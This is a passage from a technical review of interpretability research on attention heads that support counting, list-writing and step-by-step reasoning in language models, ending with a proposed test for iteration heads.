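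After 10,000 updates on the same inputs, the network that wrote lists counted correctly 95 percent of the time, and the other network did so 21 percent of the time. The list-writing network developed targeted heads in its last layer, while the other developed broad retrieval heads in its first layer. So this difference in heads doesn't require the extra reinforcement learning that many reasoning models go through. But the researchers trained only one network of each kind, so they can't say how reliably the difference appears.

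The small network also needs more information than the last letter it wrote to keep its place. In one test input, the targets b, w and k occurred in the order w, w, k, k, w, w, b, so after writing a w, the network might have to write w, k or b next.

Erasing the target characters from the input cut accuracy on the next character from 96 to 21 percent, so the network evidently fetches each character from there. Erasing the list had a smaller effect, cutting accuracy from 94 to 70 percent where the network had already listed at least one character. Erasing only the latest item caused the same drop, as one would expect if the network needs only its most recent state. Erasure left positions intact, and each item takes up exactly two tokens, so the length of the list may account for some of the remaining accuracy.

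The transplant test gave a weaker result here. The network continued from the new place in 45 percent of cases, compared with 6.7 percent when an item received its own states. But random changes of the same size also produced the expected next character 29 percent of the time. A network can be right by chance when there are only three possible characters, and this test used only eight inputs.

The small network also showed little sign of keeping a running count. A classifier could read the number of items so far with at most 34 percent accuracy from any layer, but it could read the final count at the answer position with 99 percent accuracy. This suggests that the network does most of its counting when it reaches the answer. Erasing the list at that point cut the accuracy of the final count from 95 to 59 percent, while erasing the target characters from the input had no effect.

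### The order of learning

Heads that attend from each listed character back to the separator before it appeared earlier in training than the targeted heads. By update 400, the strongest of these separator heads gave that separator an average of 27 percent of its attention, while no head gave the next target character even 1 percent.

At update 400, if the network was given a correct list, a classifier could read the final count perfectly. But the network's own lists were almost always wrong, and only 12 percent of its counts were right. It had learned to represent the length of a list before it could find the right characters to put in it.

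A separator is the same token every time, but the network uses its position to look up the next character, so by the later layers the hidden state there may contain information about which occurrence is due. Shan and colleagues suggest that the early heads carry that information into the finished item, where the next step could use it.

Switching off the strongest of these heads, in the second layer, at each listed character reduced the share of completely correct lists from 87 to 39 percent and the share of correct counts from 95 to 45 percent. With other heads from the same layer switched off, between 79 and 94 percent of the counts were correct. The head clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't show what information it carries.

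### The previous state and the next input

The targeted heads fetch x_t, the next record. The second head in the circuit of Cabannes and colleagues does the same job, but it finds x_t by subtracting positions. That wouldn't work here, because the records are unevenly spaced and the prompt doesn't number them.

The lookup therefore has to depend on the previous state. In an iteration head, changing s_{t-1} from 0 to 1 changes the next result, but the head still fetches the same input. In Qwen and Gemma, changing the hidden states of the last item makes the model fetch a different record.

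The previous state is harder to locate. In a numbered list, the model can write "4." before it looks up the fourth record, so the current token gives the model's place in the list. This is close to an iteration head, where the previous result is already at the current position. An unnumbered list has no such token, so the model's progress is in the hidden states of the last item, which usually takes up several tokens.

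These states probably reach the next step partly through attention. Replacing the whole item worked better than replacing only the last token's state, which leaves what heads can read from the item's earlier tokens unchanged. In the small network, the current token at each lookup is a separator, so anything the network uses from the last character must come through attention.

These models also differ from a parity network in that they write out x_t, the record they have just found, rather than s_t, the new result. F only has to add one, but Shan and colleagues did not find the part of the network that does this and leave it for future work.

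The number of heads also differs. An iteration head uses one head for each of its two lookups, while the researchers had to switch off 128 heads to disrupt Qwen's next lookup in most cases. Some of the 128 may be unnecessary, because the researchers fixed the group's size in advance and added heads in order of their scores.

### When all the items are identical

Listing records helps because each city gives the model a landmark in the passage. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, removed these landmarks by asking models to count identical items, such as a long row of the letter a. For each of 205 models, they measured the length up to which it usually gave the exact count. The median was 50 items and the highest 627.

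In 77 models that could answer with or without reasoning, the median gain from reasoning was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that a model can write down a running count but can't connect that count to the item it has reached, because all the items look the same. In other words, s_{t-1} is available but doesn't help the model find x_t.

Individual models differed widely from the median, however. Among six open-weight models the researchers studied more closely, reasoning raised the limit by 64 percent in one and 113 percent in another, but lowered it by 40 percent in a third. Finding the next item is probably not the only difficulty. When two models only had to copy the row, they also failed after a few hundred items, but they could copy longer rows than they could count.

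Using identical items also lets a count be transplanted without transplanting a city's name along with it. Dai and Fan replaced the hidden states of the last eight to twelve items in a row with states from a row of a different length, then let the row continue. The models' totals matched a count continued from the other row's number in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

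Hidden states can therefore carry a count even when the items have no distinguishing content. But these models built up the count while reading the input, not while writing a list. The result makes a running count in Shan and colleagues' experiments more plausible, but it doesn't show that there was one.

### Adding landmarks and writing the counts

Researchers can also put landmarks back into a row of identical items. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided lists such as "apple, apple, apple" into short groups with vertical bars. They told the models to write the count for each group and then add the counts up. The table shows accuracy in percent:

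| List | Written steps | Qwen2.5-7B, 11 to 20 items | GPT-4o, 91 to 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | No | 38 | 24 |
| Undivided | Yes | 45 | 26 |
| Divided | No | 20 | 11 |
| Divided | Yes | 95 | 86 |

Neither the bars nor the written steps helped much alone. With both, a model can match each written count to a group in the input, and each group is short enough to count without further steps.

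In Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states at the end of each group contain the count for that group. Heads in the later layers retrieve that count when the model writes it. Hasani and colleagues blocked heads one at a time and found that head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for the group counts, while head 1 in the same layer mattered most for the final sum.

They also tested whether the sum depends on the written counts. In their example, one response has group counts of 7, 4 and 8, totalling 19, and another has 5, 6 and 3, totalling 14. When they swapped the hidden states behind the 4 and the 6, the totals shifted towards 21 and 12, as they should if the model adds up what those states represent. The prompt had not changed, so the model was not simply recounting the items.

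This method is only partly iterative. The count for the second group doesn't depend on the count for the first, so the model doesn't need a previous state until the final sum, when attention has to fetch several earlier results at once.

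## Other pretrained models: heads that reread earlier steps

Besides models that list records, researchers have looked inside pretrained models that solve logic puzzles, word problems and competition mathematics. They have found several kinds of attention heads that matter when a model writes out its reasoning.

A head in a pretrained model should meet three requirements to be comparable to an iteration head. The order of the steps should determine where it attends, regardless of the text there. Blocking it should make the next step wrong, not only the final answer. It should also work on tasks with different successor functions. The second head in the networks of Cabannes and colleagues met all three requirements. It followed the order of the inputs, parity accuracy fell close to chance without it, and it still worked on a new task that only the second MLP had to learn.

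A comparable head could fetch either the next input or an earlier result, which in ordinary text may be several words back.

### Where the heads attend

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, made an early attempt to trace written reasoning inside a language model. They used Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, and puzzles about invented categories, so that it couldn't answer from memorized facts. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to decide whether Max is bright. Its written answer has the form of an iterative task:

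| Written sentence | Role |
|---|---|
| Max is a lempus | Starting state |
| Lempuses are tumpuses | Next input, copied from the question |
| Max is a tumpus | New state |
| Tumpuses are bright | Next input, copied from the question |
| Max is bright | Final state |

The question gives these facts in the opposite order, so the model can't find the next one by counting positions. It has to look for a fact about lempuses because Max is a lempus.

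Dutta and colleagues found that heads in the first half of the network move information between related categories. If numpuses are rompuses, for example, these heads copy information about numpuses to the position of "rompuses". A later head that searches for numpuses can then find the word that should come next. Pan and colleagues discuss these early heads alongside the iteration head, but the early heads attend by how the categories are related, not by the order of the steps.

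From the 16th layer on, other heads write the answer token for each step. They take it from the worked examples in the prompt, the question, or the steps the model has already written, so some of them reread earlier steps. How much they rely on those steps varies within a single answer.

It is harder to tell whether the model depends on that rereading. When it writes "Max is a tumpus", it could get the category from the question or from the sentence it has just written. Changing the category only in the written sentence would show which source matters. Dutta and colleagues instead observed all the parallel paths without disabling any, because other heads in a large model often take over when one is disabled.

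General copying heads could do much of this work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for such heads by hiding a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking a question about it. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head attended most strongly to that token in the hidden sentence while the model was writing the same token. If k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g is the set the head copies, its retrieval score is

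|g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Over about 600 tests per model, 3 to 6 percent of heads averaged above 0.1, the threshold for calling them retrieval heads.

These heads could also copy from written steps. Suppose someone buys three boxes of four pens and gives five pens away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". To write the second step, it has to copy the 12 from the first step and the 5 from the question. In the notation for iterative tasks, 12 is s_1 and 5 is x_2. One copying head could fetch both. Its attention map might then look as if the head follows the order of the steps, although it only copies whichever number comes next in the sentence.

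However, the retrieval score doesn't measure copying from the model's own steps. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates the definition, a head's attention covers both the prompt and the text generated so far, but only tokens copied from the hidden sentence count. A head that copied only from written steps would therefore score zero. Retrieval heads plausibly reread steps too, since the operation is the same, but the score can't be used to confirm this.

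### What happens without these heads

Wu and colleagues switched off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and tested it on exam questions, questions that combine several facts, and grade-school mathematics. Performance fell considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning, but changed little when it gave only the answer. The model typically erred by overlooking important information in the question and making something up instead.

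Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers depend mainly on knowledge stored in the MLPs. This can't fully explain the results on the mathematics problems, because the numbers appear only in the question. A model of this size probably solves few of these problems without written steps, so switching off heads could not lower its accuracy much. The model also has to copy many more times in a written solution, and each copy can go wrong.

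The experiment therefore shows that written reasoning depends on these heads, but not that they connect one step to the next, because switching off a head stops it from copying from the question as well as from the steps. Blocking only the head's attention to the model's own steps would separate these two effects. Checking the next written number would also be more informative than checking the final answer.

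Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 32 short word problems, each with and without written steps. They then took the output of one head at one token of the written steps and inserted it into the run without steps, at the point where the model was about to answer. They repeated this for every head and every token.

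Inserting the output of a single head had no meaningful effect. The researchers then grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most influential heads for each group and inserted all their outputs together. They measured the effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. On average, the divergence from the run with written steps fell from 0.387 to 0.242, a reduction of 38 percent.

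Individual results varied widely. The probability of the tracked answer token rose from 45.4 to 85.5 percent in one addition problem and fell from 23.9 to 2.5 percent in one subtraction problem. Most of the selected heads were in the middle layers, and head 10 in layer 14 appeared repeatedly.

The experiment proceeds step by step, but it transfers information from each token of the steps directly to the final answer in a different run, not from one written step to the next. When the model is about to write the 7 in "12 − 5 = 7", its heads may already be promoting 7. Inserting their outputs at the answer position would then make 7 more likely even if none of those heads had carried an earlier result forward.

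Outputs from a different problem also had an effect, but a weaker one. Dura and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the signal is reusable across problems. That part could include something as simple as a tendency to write a number. Random vectors did not produce the same improvement, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain it.

The researchers also switched off the selected heads and counted how many of the 32 problems the model still solved. For comparison, they switched off heads chosen at random, as well as heads selected by how much inserting random vectors into them had helped:

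| Heads switched off | With written steps | Answer only | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected with the written steps | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected with random vectors | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The difference between 0 and 12 problems is large even for such a small test. But the selected heads were also important for bare equations such as 14 + 312, which involve no written steps, so some of them probably help with arithmetic in general. Turning off heads selected with random vectors damaged written reasoning almost as much, which suggests that the selection method partly picks out heads the model needs for many purposes. With the selected heads off, the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces its answer or mixed in details from the example problem. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning, rather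 than as a circuit used only for reasoning.

### Heads that appear in reasoning training

Heads that become important only when a model learns to write long solutions might be better candidates. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to a model's predictions, kept the most important connections as a circuit, and looked for heads that were in the circuit only after training.

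To draw these circuits, the researchers contrasted how the two kinds of model typically begin a response. A base model might begin "To determine the molecular", and a reasoning model "Okay, so I have this problem". This contrast could pick out heads that set the style of a response as well as heads that help solve the problem.

Park and colleagues switched off between five and ten heads of each kind in two models that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the 2024 AIME and on AMC, two American mathematics competitions:

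| Heads switched off | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New after reasoning training | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The AIME set has 30 problems, so the fall in the smaller model is one problem and the rise in the larger model is four. In the smaller model, heads from the trivia circuit mattered far more than the new ones. These results don't support the idea that the new heads play a special role in carrying out a computation.

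Other training methods gave stronger but equally puzzling effects. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions, switching off about ten of the new heads sharply reduced every score, often to near zero. They also took heads that had emerged under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and halved those heads' outputs in the original model. Its AIME score fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent, but its score on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, rose from 56 to 63. Strengthening the same heads by 30 percent also raised the MATH score, to 60. Since both changes raised that score, it is hard to assign these heads a single function.

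Park and colleagues selected these heads for their contribution to the output, which doesn't show where the heads attend, and they don't examine attention targets in their main analysis. The heads may fetch inputs, reread results or do neither, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning training produces anything like an iteration head.

### The same heads on different tasks

The evidence for reusability is strongest for retrieval heads. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the 12 strongest heads in a version of Llama-2 7B were active whatever the hidden sentence was, although weaker heads responded only to some contexts. Switching off retrieval heads reduced a model's score on questions about news articles by up to 23.1 percent.

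The same heads persist through further training. Retrieval scores in a base model and its later versions had a correlation above 0.8, while the correlation between different model families was below 0.1. Pretraining therefore seems to form these heads. This is compatible with the conjecture that code in the training data builds reusable circuits, but Wu and colleagues did not vary the data to test it.

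Dutta and colleagues found considerable overlap among the heads that Llama-2 uses to select its next sentence, copy a fact and draw a conclusion. This reuse is within one kind of puzzle, so it is weaker evidence than reuse between puzzles and arithmetic.

Park and colleagues found a broader overlap in Qwen3-8B, where no heads were active only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the model used many more heads, and switching off some of the extra ones raised its 2024 AIME score from 30.0 to 36.6 percent. The model evidently also uses the heads that support long written solutions when it answers directly.

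To identify an iteration head in a pretrained model, researchers would have to find a head that attends to x_t on two tasks with different rules, and show that without it the model fails at the next step on both. Reuse across tasks is not enough, because a head that copies words or helps with arithmetic will also be useful on many tasks.

### Does the order of the written steps matter?

A head whose target depends on the order of the steps would be of little use if a model paid no attention to that order. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that order matters surprisingly little for the final answer. They had a model write a solution, shuffled the text in various ways, and then gave it to the same model or a different one, which had to provide only the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for one of their eight combinations of models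 from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families:

| Written solution | Exam questions | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Original order | 84.2 | 72.3 |

Shuffling the sentences hardly reduced accuracy. Even randomly shuffled words gave much higher accuracy than no solution, and keeping words together in threes recovered about 60 percent of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Wang and Wei conclude that a written solution helps mainly through which words it contains and which words appear close together, an effect they call local co-occurrence activation.

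They also tested simpler explanations. On multiple-choice questions, removing sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference. Encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the solutions must have contained something more specific than relevant vocabulary. Hard mathematics sometimes required blocks of five words, perhaps because a calculation such as "12 − 5 = 7" spans several words.

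To find where the model uses this local order, Wang and Wei ran it on text with all the words shuffled and replaced its hidden states with those from the three-word version. Replacing the states in layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in support for the correct answer, while replacing those in later layers recovered much less. This is consistent with the model combining neighbouring words early on. The experiment doesn't show which heads are involved, because each replacement changed the whole residual stream.

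These results are good evidence that a model doesn't have to go through a finished solution to give its answer. Heads that search for relevant words could be enough. In the example with the pens, "12 − 5 = 7" contains the result wherever it appears in the text.

By that point, however, the model that wrote the solution has already done the calculation. An iteration head works earlier, while the model is writing, when the order of the steps can be essential. In polynomial iteration on 3, 5, 2, for example, the states are 1, 6 and 2. If a researcher swaps the first two states before the model writes the third, a network with an iteration head will write 1 × 2 + 1 = 3 instead of 2. Wang and Wei did not shuffle the steps of an unfinished solution, so their account can be right even if models use iteration heads.

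### Testing for an iteration head directly

None of these studies was designed to find an iteration head. The targeted heads that Shan and colleagues found in Qwen3 and Gemma 4 are closer to iteration heads, because they attend to the next record and the model often gets the next line wrong without them. However, every variant of that task uses the same rule of adding one.

A more direct test could use parity and polynomial iteration themselves, prompting a pretrained model to write only the states, with one token per state and no separators. The restriction is needed because a model that first repeated the input in words would no longer need to fetch it when computing the result.

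Researchers could select heads that attend to x_t on one set of parity problems, then block that attention at a single step on another set. They would have to block all the likely heads together, so that an unblocked head couldn't take over. If the model needs those heads to find its input, it should then predict the next state no better than chance. Blocking the same heads during polynomial iteration would test whether the model also uses them when it applies a different rule.

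Changing the digits while keeping the length fixed would show whether the heads attend to inputs by their order or by their content. The changes should include long runs of the same digit, to rule out heads that match recent text. Adding unrelated text before the problem would test whether the heads still attend to the t-th input when its absolute position changes, as they should.
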